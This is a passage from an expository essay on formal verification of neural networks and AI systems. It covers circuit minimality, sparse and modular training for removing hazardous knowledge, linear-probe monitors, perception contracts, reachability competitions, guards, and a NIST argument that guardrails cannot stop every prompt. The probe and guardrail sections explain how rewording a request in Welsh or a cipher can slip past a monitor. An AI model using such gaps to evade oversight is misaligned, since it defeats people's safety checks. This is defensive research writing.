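| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

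The sampling search takes less than a second, but most of its circuits stop matching the network somewhere in a region of images that look almost identical to the samples. The proved circuits hold throughout by construction and need only one to three more components. (The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.)

These guarantees are narrow, though. Each covers only three images and their surroundings, and widening the surroundings makes the circuit larger. For the digit network, a region five times as wide raised the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the width raised it to 7.9 of the 8 filters. The tolerance is also loose. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 points of the network's, but the scores for the other digits were free to change, so a circuit could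 pass and still choose the wrong digit. An alternative criterion requires the correct digit to keep at least half of its lead over its closest rival. This was easier to meet, as the sampled circuits needed only about 5 neurons and 73 per cent of them met it.

In the proofs about replacement values, circuits found with zeros or averages held over the region of possible values only 33 to 63 per cent of the time, while the proved circuits again always held. These proofs have a subtler weakness, however, because the replacement values come from images very close to the one the circuit is working on and so already carry much of the right answer. In one run the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. Hadad and colleagues left that case out of their results, but it shows that a circuit can pass this test because of the patched activations rather than its own components.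 For CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was much tighter, the proved circuit kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took an hour and a half to find.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is easier to understand and verify if it contains nothing unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

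- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. Since any value XORed with itself gives 0, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and the network's output is x₂.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
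| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

v₂ and v₃ can be removed together from the locally minimal circuit, even though each component seems essential on its own. A search that removes one component at a time would never reveal this.

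The last two circuits share no components, yet both compute the network's output perfectly. So proving that a circuit is faithful and minimal doesn't prove that it is the only part of the network computing that output. An engineer who wants to extract a module and run it alone could use either circuit, but someone who deletes v₁ to switch off a behaviour might find that it has no effect while v₂ and v₄ remain.

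The one-at-a-time search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, since v₁ is faithful alone but not with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the verifier checks both guarantees together, provided that the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs and that any mixture of reachable activations is reachable. The second requirement is demanding, and the two-unit network above fails it. With inputs between −1 and 1, each unit can output 2, but they can never do so together.

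Finding the smallest circuit takes far more work. The researchers looked for sets of components whose removal breaks the network. Again assuming the condition holds, every faithful circuit must keep at least one member of each such set, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits from the simpler search matched this limit, so they were as small as possible. But even with 34 neurons and sets of at most three, the method needed thousands of verifier calls per image.

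The choice of sample inputs is also arbitrary, and different samples can lead to different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a discovered circuit is stable, relative to a stated set of examples and a stated kind of change. The paper cautions against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model, because the circuit captures only part of the computation.

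### Training with few connections

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so any boundary drawn after training cuts through many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to have few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

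The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other component was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace it.

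The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention step copies the kind to the end of the string. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. The other 32 do nothing important on the test examples, but other text might send signals through them, so a proof of separability would have to bound their effect.

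Understanding a circuit can also reveal where it will fail. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did start to make mistakes on long nested lists. An ordinary model of similar ability made the same mistake. Separating a module therefore doesn't make it correct, since this circuit had passed its test and still shared the complete model's errors.

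Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. The researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. More complex behaviour also produces messier circuits. The full bracket circuit has about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and tracing it without examples of the task would probably be hard.

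A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This might eventually help with the unused connections, since someone could examine each one directly. A hundredfold increase in computation may also be practical for a small module built for a single purpose.

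### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

Gradient routing is a less drastic approach that leaves the network dense but controls which parameters learn what. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of changes to the parameters that would reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block parts of that list depending on what the example is about. For example, text about viruses could be allowed to change only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can later delete.

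Their clearest demonstration uses a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for all images of 0 to 4, so the second half held almost no information about those digits that a decoder of that kind could use.

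The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to reserved neurons, then deleted those neurons. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion initially harmed general performance more. They briefly retrained the model on general text, and then on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. After that, the error was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

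Labels for dangerous text are never complete, which is one reason to prefer routing to leaving that text out of training. Once some labelled examples have taught the reserved parameters a subject, unlabelled examples on the same subject tend to update those parameters too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge still reaches the other parameters, using models trained on English and Spanish stories with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When the training text included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (word fragments), the parameters outside the reserved set learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7 per cent. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

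Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed. A model that had learned biology before a standard "unlearning" method suppressed it needed only 13 million. Their method took 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

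In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own add-on module in every layer. Their four modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so a developer can serve 16 versions of one model by switching modules on and off. Gradually turning up a single module restores performance on its subject and leaves general performance unchanged, which is good evidence that the module holds the knowledge. At every size tested, up to 5 billion parameters, the models behaved much like models trained on filtered data.

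One way to measure what a model knows is to find how far into its training an ordinary model does equally well. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines did as well on those stories as an ordinary model 61 per cent of the way through training. For a model trained with those stories filtered out of its data, the figure was 65 per cent. Much of the remaining ability is knowledge of English, which no module boundary can separate from knowledge about deadlines. The same problem is more serious when removing virology from a model that keeps the rest of biology.

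All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router picks a few for each token. They add eight experts to every layer, train them on hazardous text, and train the original experts on ordinary text. They then delete the new experts before release.

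On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, putting the new experts back raises the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The two versions are otherwise identical. But the lower score also depends on a cleanup step that suppresses knowledge left in the old experts and other shared parts. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6. Most of the reduction therefore came from suppressing knowledge that had never moved into the new experts. After further training on ordinary text with the life sciences taken out, the score rose to 55.0 per cent. The standard unlearning method did much worse, ending at 82.0.

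Removing knowledge from a model weakens some of its abilities more than others. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Qwen3.5, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent, and across the models more than half of the losses were in biology and health subjects. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent, though later training reversed most of that drop.

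A part that a developer can delete is still not separable in the sense that verification requires. The modules exchange activations with the rest of the model, and nobody can write a specification for "knows virology" in terms of activations. All the evidence that the knowledge is gone comes from tests and attempts at retraining. Deletion has an advantage over proof because a deleted part needs no verification, but it does not show what the remaining network can do.

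### Replacing the network with code

Another option is to replace the neural network entirely with ordinary code. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT published a method called MIPS that trains a small network on a task, works out the algorithm it has learned, and writes that algorithm as a Python program. It suits recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a few internal values forward. MIPS simplifies the network, looks for a pattern that lets it relabel the internal values as whole numbers or bits, and then searches for short formulas that reproduce every update to those values.

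Binary addition is a good example. The network reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and its internal state has to record whether there is a 1 to carry. The whole algorithm comes down to two rules:

- The next digit of the answer is a XOR b XOR carry.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of a, b and the old carry are 1.

There are only eight combinations of a, b and carry, so anyone can check both rules completely. It follows by induction that the program adds numbers of any length correctly. A neural network verifier couldn't prove that for the original network, because such verifiers work on inputs of a fixed size.

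This also avoids having to show that the explanation fits the network, because the program does the job instead. Checking the program against its specification will expose any error the extraction introduced, and the network's leftover noise no longer matters.

MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Language models have since become far better programmers, so the comparison would look different today. If a task is simple enough to express in a short program, the obvious first step now is to ask a model to write it, and the result is just as easy to verify. Extraction would be most useful when people have examples of a task but can't describe it, and then they have no specification to check the program against. They could still read the program to see what it does, which they can't do with a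 network's weights.

Later work on a more complicated network did not produce complete code for it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network's memory consists of 96 "channels", each a grid laid over the board, and most of them hold its plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box or the player will move right from that square. The network extends planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and erases stretches that run into walls.

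The researchers understood this well enough to make the network solve a 40 by 40 board by strengthening the weights that extend paths, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. But they couldn't label 21 of the channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37, which were supposed to matter little for planning, still reduced it by 10.5 per cent. A program written from this description would leave out whatever those channels contribute, so it would be a different player from the network and probably a weaker one.

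### The linear probe

Earlier studies of the same Sokoban network had used linear probes to read its plans. A linear probe is about the smallest useful module there is. It multiplies each activation in some layer of a large model by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Developers can use one as a monitor, for example to flag conversations in which someone asks for help with a weapon.

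Verifying a linear probe's arithmetic takes very little computation. The probe's total is lowest when each activation with a positive weight is at the bottom of its allowed range and each activation with a negative weight is at the top. This gives the exact minimum, and because the probe has no ReLU units, the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases. A probe that reads 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications.

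It is hard to prove what the activations mean. Suppose a probe reads two of them and flags a request when a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1. It is easy to prove that the probe flags every request for which a₁ is at least 0.7 and a₂ is at least 0.5. Suppose dangerous requests in English produce values of around 0.8 and 0.6. The same requests in Welsh, or in a cipher, might produce 0.2 and 0.1 because the model represents the danger in other activations. The proof would still be correct, but the probe would miss those requests. Proving that the probe flags every dangerous request would require proving how the whole model turns text into those two numbers, which using a small module was supposed to avoid. The safeNLP guards have the same problem because they depend on Sentence-BERT.

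A probe can also pick up information that the model holds but mostly doesn't act on from the place where the probe reads it. Taufeeque and colleagues compared ways of changing the Sokoban player's next move by editing its activations. Edits based on a probe for the player's own movement succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time, while edits to the channels they had identified succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time. For the movement of boxes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 82.5 and 86.3 per cent. So a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is reading the part of the network that drives the behaviour.

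Training might narrow the gap. Cloud and colleagues suggest using routed parameters as a detector, because if a capability sits in one module, strong activity there means the model is using it. How well this works depends on how completely the capability is confined to that module. In the models that Jin and colleagues modified, the added experts received 65 to 76 per cent of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, and up to 20 per cent on ordinary text. A monitor on those experts would raise some false alarms and would miss any computation done elsewhere in the model.

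## What do verified parts prove about the whole system?

A proof about a module holds only for inputs that meet the proof's assumptions, even if the module is as simple as a linear probe. The rest of the system supplies those inputs, so to prove something about the whole system, engineers have to show that each part's outputs meet the assumptions made about the next part's inputs.

### Contracts

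A contract states that a module guarantees certain outputs if its inputs meet stated assumptions. If module A's guaranteed outputs always satisfy module B's assumptions, then B's guarantee holds whenever A's assumptions hold. This can be established without analysing A and B as one large network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach for systems that mix learned and conventional parts.

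Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It has three parts, each with a contract:

- A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, ten times a second. In daylight, the estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance.
- A small controller network reads the estimate and the speed and outputs a brake request between 0 and 1. For every estimate up to 32 metres and every speed up to 20 m/s, the request exceeds 0.5.
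- A braking rule, written as ordinary code, applies the brakes fully when a request exceeds 0.5 and holds them until the car stops. On a dry road the car slows by at least 8 m/s every second, so it stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

Suppose the obstacle comes into view more than 30 metres away. The car travels at most 2 metres between images, so unless it has already braked, the camera takes an image when the true distance is between 28 and 30 metres. The estimate is then at most 32 metres, so the request exceeds 0.5 and the car stops at least 3 metres short of the obstacle.

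The controller has only two inputs, so a verifier should prove its contract easily. The braking contract follows from basic physics and a measurement of the brakes. But nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an obstacle 30 metres away in daylight, so a verifier checking the perception network has no defined region of inputs to search. The verifier could prove that the network's estimate barely changes when the pixels of one photograph change by 1/255, but the chain needs a guarantee for every image the camera might take.

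This specification gap matters because the guarantee for the whole chain depends on the perception contract. If fog raises the error to 6 metres, the estimated distance may stay above 32 metres until the obstacle is 26 metres away, and the car may be only 24 metres away when the next image arrives. The car then hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s, even though the proofs about the controller and brakes are still correct.

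*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested a similar system in a driving simulator. The car had to use two standard vision networks to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. When the controllers received the true positions and distances, all 54 runs were safe. When they received the networks' estimates, only the nine runs under clear skies were safe. The other 45 ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

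Miao and colleagues then added a correction based on a perception contract, which specifies the estimates the network may give for each true state of the car. The correction works out the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate and acts as if the riskiest of them were real. They proved that this keeps the car safe as long as the contract holds. However, they had to learn the contract from about 5,000 examples, and on new data the true state fell outside the predicted set nearly 9 per cent of the time. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, but the other 12 remained unsafe because the contract had failed.

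### Working backwards from safety

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out what perception has to get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

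The researchers modelled only the controller and the plane's movement, leaving out the camera and the network. They divided position and heading into three bands each. With perfect perception, the model never reached an unsafe state. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and traced backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that lead there. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption, which is the least that perception must satisfy to keep the modelled plane safe.

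The network can meet this requirement without being accurate. Suppose the plane is to the right of the line and pointing further right. The network can report that the plane is centred and pointing right, or that it is to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead, because the controller turns left in either case.

Proving that TaxiNet meets the assumption is infeasible, for the same reason as in the car example, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking it at run time. A monitor tracks the estimates and aborts the run if their sequence is no longer a safe one. The plane's true position may not be available at run time, so the monitor uses a stricter version of the assumption that depends only on the estimates. With three position bands, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states, compared with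 92,709 for the model, and took 82 seconds to compute.

In the model, the monitored system is safe if aborting is safe. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It rises more slowly when the network is more accurate.

The monitor also relies heavily on the model of the plane. Each command moves the modelled plane in exactly one way, so the monitor can infer the plane's position from the commands without trusting the camera. In the three-band version, the monitor's seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach. The model leaves out wind and wet tarmac, and either could make the inferred position wrong.

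### Estimating how often perception is good enough

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, estimated the risk without such a monitor. The group ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position and heading. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct heading only 67.5 per cent of the time. The group then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker combined the table with the model of the plane and computed the chance of leaving the taxiway. The table's size depends on the number of possible answers, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks that are far too large to verify.

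They also tested a run-time check that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and on those the accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent. In the model, each retry is independent, so three failures in a row happen only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But in practice, low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

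The table is also reliable only if future images come from the same distribution as the images used to build it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet judged the heading correctly 91 per cent of the time in bright images and 54 per cent in dark ones. They then computed the worst-case chance of straying too far from the centre line within 40 time steps, for a plane that starts centred and straight at least 90 per cent of the time.

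| Lighting | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the risk in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for chaining results about single stretches of taxiing. Suppose each stretch fails with probability at most ε, and each success leaves the plane within the range of conditions assumed at the start. Then the chance of any failure in k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 1 per cent, this bound reaches 63 per cent after 100 stretches, so a low bound for one stretch may guarantee very little about a week of taxiing.

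*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two approaches. It bounds the perception error statistically, then checks that the system stays safe for every error within the bound. The bound still comes from data, so a change in lighting could invalidate it as well.

### Small controllers in a feedback loop

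Even with perfect sensors, a proof about a controller's outputs doesn't show that the vehicle stays safe, because each output changes the vehicle's state, which then becomes the controller's next input. Verifiers for these loops compute a reachable set, a region that contains every state the system could be in at each moment, and check that it contains no unsafe states.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such tools. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, whose controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows four of the tasks.

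| Task | Hidden neurons | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 100 | 50 in 5 s | proved by all four tools in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Fly a quadrotor to a set height | 192 | 50 in 5 s | proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle | 128 | 30 in 6 s | proved by two tools after ordinary training, and by all four after robust training |
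| Keep within a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 512 | 40 in 40 s | not proved |

These proofs cover whole sets of starting states, but the sets are often small. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after its developers shrank each starting range to a hundredth of its width. In another task, a controller balances a pole on a cart, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved the required property for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the benchmark specifies, but no tool proved it for the full ranges.

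The bounds loosen over time because each step starts from the overestimate left by the step before. Suppose a controller halves a vehicle's distance x from its target at every step by adding the correction u = −x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it bounds the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bounds are about ±58, although the vehicle is within 0.001 of the target.

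The competition tools avoid the worst of this by recording how the control signal depends on the state. They still have to approximate the non-linear parts of the network and the vehicle, and those errors accumulate. On the docking task, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its reachable set exploded. Splitting the set of starting states into smaller boxes helps, but CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor.

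Training the robot's controller on whole sets of states instead of single points also cut the time CORA's proof took from 412 seconds to 2.3. Certified training for image classifiers uses the same idea.

Another way to avoid the accumulation is to find an invariant, a set of safe states that the system can never leave once inside. A proof for one step then covers all later steps. Such a set is hard to find, and it has to allow for every disturbance the system may meet.

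Some of the competition's results depend on assumptions about people and hardware. VerticalCAS is a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In one scenario, the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. The tools proved that it stays out of the danger zone for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together, the pilot's aircraft enters the zone. A proof about the networks therefore needs a contract for the pilot too.

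Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range on time, but immrax found a violation. Its model had the controller reacting continuously, whereas in the benchmark the controller reacts every 0.05 seconds.

The benchmarks were identical in 2025 and 2026, and the tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties in both years. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

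### Guards

Another option is to leave the large network unverified and put a small trusted guard between it and the outside world. In the car example, a large network could plan the whole journey while the braking rule overrides it near obstacles. The proof then has to cover only the guard, the brakes and the distance measurement. If a radar with a known error limit measures the distance, conventional engineering can cover all three.

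*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding AI components with simpler systems that check them, so that confidence in the whole system depends as little as possible on trusting the AI. Critical control systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present.

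But many guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and only learned perception does this well, so the guard has the same specification gap. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest limiting each guard to narrow operating conditions, combining guards that work in different ways, and checking complex guards with successively simpler ones, the last of which are conventionally engineered components.

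A second guard adds less protection if it tends to fail when the first one does. Fog that blocks one camera's view will probably block another's, but a radar might still work, and that is a better reason to add it than its accuracy alone.

A guard for a chatbot, such as safeNLP, has a harder job because no simpler sensor can measure whether a request is harmful. Guards suit tasks where the output is much easier to check than to produce, such as finding a mathematical proof.

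Guards also do little about the accidents Perrow described, which come from unforeseen interactions between parts. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such failures often happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, the plane's automatic trim system. Contracts have the same weakness, because engineers can't check an assumption they didn't think to write down.

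### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework meant to extend formal guarantees to very powerful AI. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

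In contract terms, the world model is a very large assumption. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the model will usually be too inaccurate for the proof to mean much. Proofs are about symbols, and biology has no complete set of rules for deducing, for example, that a new molecule will not harm people. Even with perfect rules, engineers could not measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical machine would need continual inspections to remain valid, because parts wear out and people tamper with them.

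Omohundro and other defenders of the framework reply that a useful guarantee doesn't require a model of everything. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to reason about and use cautious bounds instead of exact predictions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what mathematics or physics makes impossible. They want to build safety on such limits, for example with hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it.

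The braking example supports part of this reply. Its contract needs only a minimum rate of slowing, not a detailed model of the tyres. But it also needs a dry road, and ice would break it no matter how carefully the proof was checked. When a hazard depends on a few measurable quantities, engineers can often find cautious limits and monitor whether they still hold. I see no comparable limits for an AI that gives medical advice or tries to persuade people, where people disagree even about the specification.

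Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative, but in practice these proposals overlap with the use of guards. A verified component that blocks dangerous actions by a larger AI is a guard, and it needs a world model to judge which actions are dangerous.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning text written to make an AI break its rules. The proof does not apply to verified modules. If it did, it would undermine much of the work on them.

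*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy that blocks some prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. Its theorem is that, for any such checker, some true statement about the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker will accept. The argument uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".

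There are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so this statement is true for some x. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for some x. A short program could then try every pair of prompt and proof until the checker accepted one, and print the prompt x from that pair. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits and prints x, which contradicts the statement.

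The result is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, following a 1974 paper by Gregory Chaitin. The statement that can't be proved is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter doesn't need to know that to decide whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks everything would stop every adversarial prompt, though it would be useless. So the result doesn't establish that some harmful prompt must get past any given filter.

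Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length. In one case of the proof, the statement is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's refusal to accept the statement as support for the theorem, but a checker should refuse to accept a false statement.

NIST's practical conclusion may still be right. Language is ambiguous, attackers keep finding new wordings, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST advises developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan for quick recovery. The record of attacks justifies that advice even without the argument based on Gödel.

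When a ReLU network has a fixed specification made up of linear limits on its inputs and outputs, checking it comes down to finitely many linear problems, so every true property of this kind has a proof. Finding that proof for a large network may take an infeasible amount of computation, but incompleteness is not the obstacle. The ACAS Xu proofs are of this kind, and the NIST proof gives no reason to doubt them.

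## Does a verified result survive when AI changes quickly?

Each ACAS Xu proof concerns one fixed set of weights. If the developers retrain a network, even slightly, its old proofs no longer apply, because every bound in them came from the old weights.

The two-unit network that illustrated branch and bound shows the problem. With both inputs between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds 2.5. Suppose further training changes one of its weights from 1 to w, so that

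y = ReLU(wx₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For any w of at least 1, the largest output is 1 + w. The property still holds when w is 1.1, since the largest output is 2.1, but fails when w is 1.6, since the largest output is 2.6. The old proof doesn't cover either network.

Developers change networks for reasons such as correcting mistakes, adapting to a new task or saving memory by rounding the weights. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that having to verify a network from scratch after each change is one reason developers still judge networks mainly by test accuracy.

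### Reusing the case splits

The verifier can reuse part of its earlier work. In the two-unit network, it needed five bounding calculations: one for the whole square, two after the first split and two after the second. Three of those five cases needed no further splitting. For w = 1.1, the verifier can go straight to these three cases, so it needs only three calculations. The new bounds are 2, 2.1 and 2.1.

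This is safe however much the weights have changed, because the verifier recomputes every bound. If a bound is too loose, the verifier splits that case further. If the property has become false, the verifier can still find a counterexample, such as (1, 0) when w is 1.6.

IVAN, Ugare and colleagues' tool, also drops splits that barely tightened the bounds last time and favours units whose splits helped most. They tested it on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit whole numbers. On five image classifiers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting again after 16-bit rounding, and 1.25 to 2 times as fast after the coarser 8-bit rounding. On the harder ACAS Xu problems, the old splits were still so useful after 16-bit rounding that IVAN cut the total time from 305 seconds to 32.

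IVAN saves less time the more the weights change. Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in the image classifiers by up to a set percentage. At 2 per cent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. At 5 per cent, it was slower on one of the five networks, and at 10 per cent it was slower on four, because the old splits no longer suited the new network and following them wasted time. Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2 per cent test changes a network more than typical rounding or fine-tuning does. But retraining from a new random start changes the weights by far more than 10 per cent, so the old splits would probably not help.

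They also proved that sufficiently small changes to the last layer never require new splits. The largest permitted change is the proof's margin divided by the largest possible size of the signal entering that layer. In the two-unit network, the margin is 0.5 and the signal (the vector of the two units' outputs) has a length of at most 2, so the output weights can change by up to 0.25. Raising one of them from 1 to 1.25 brings the largest output to exactly 2.5.

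### Reusing conclusions

A verifier could save more time by reusing what it has already proved, but most such conclusions depend on the exact weights.

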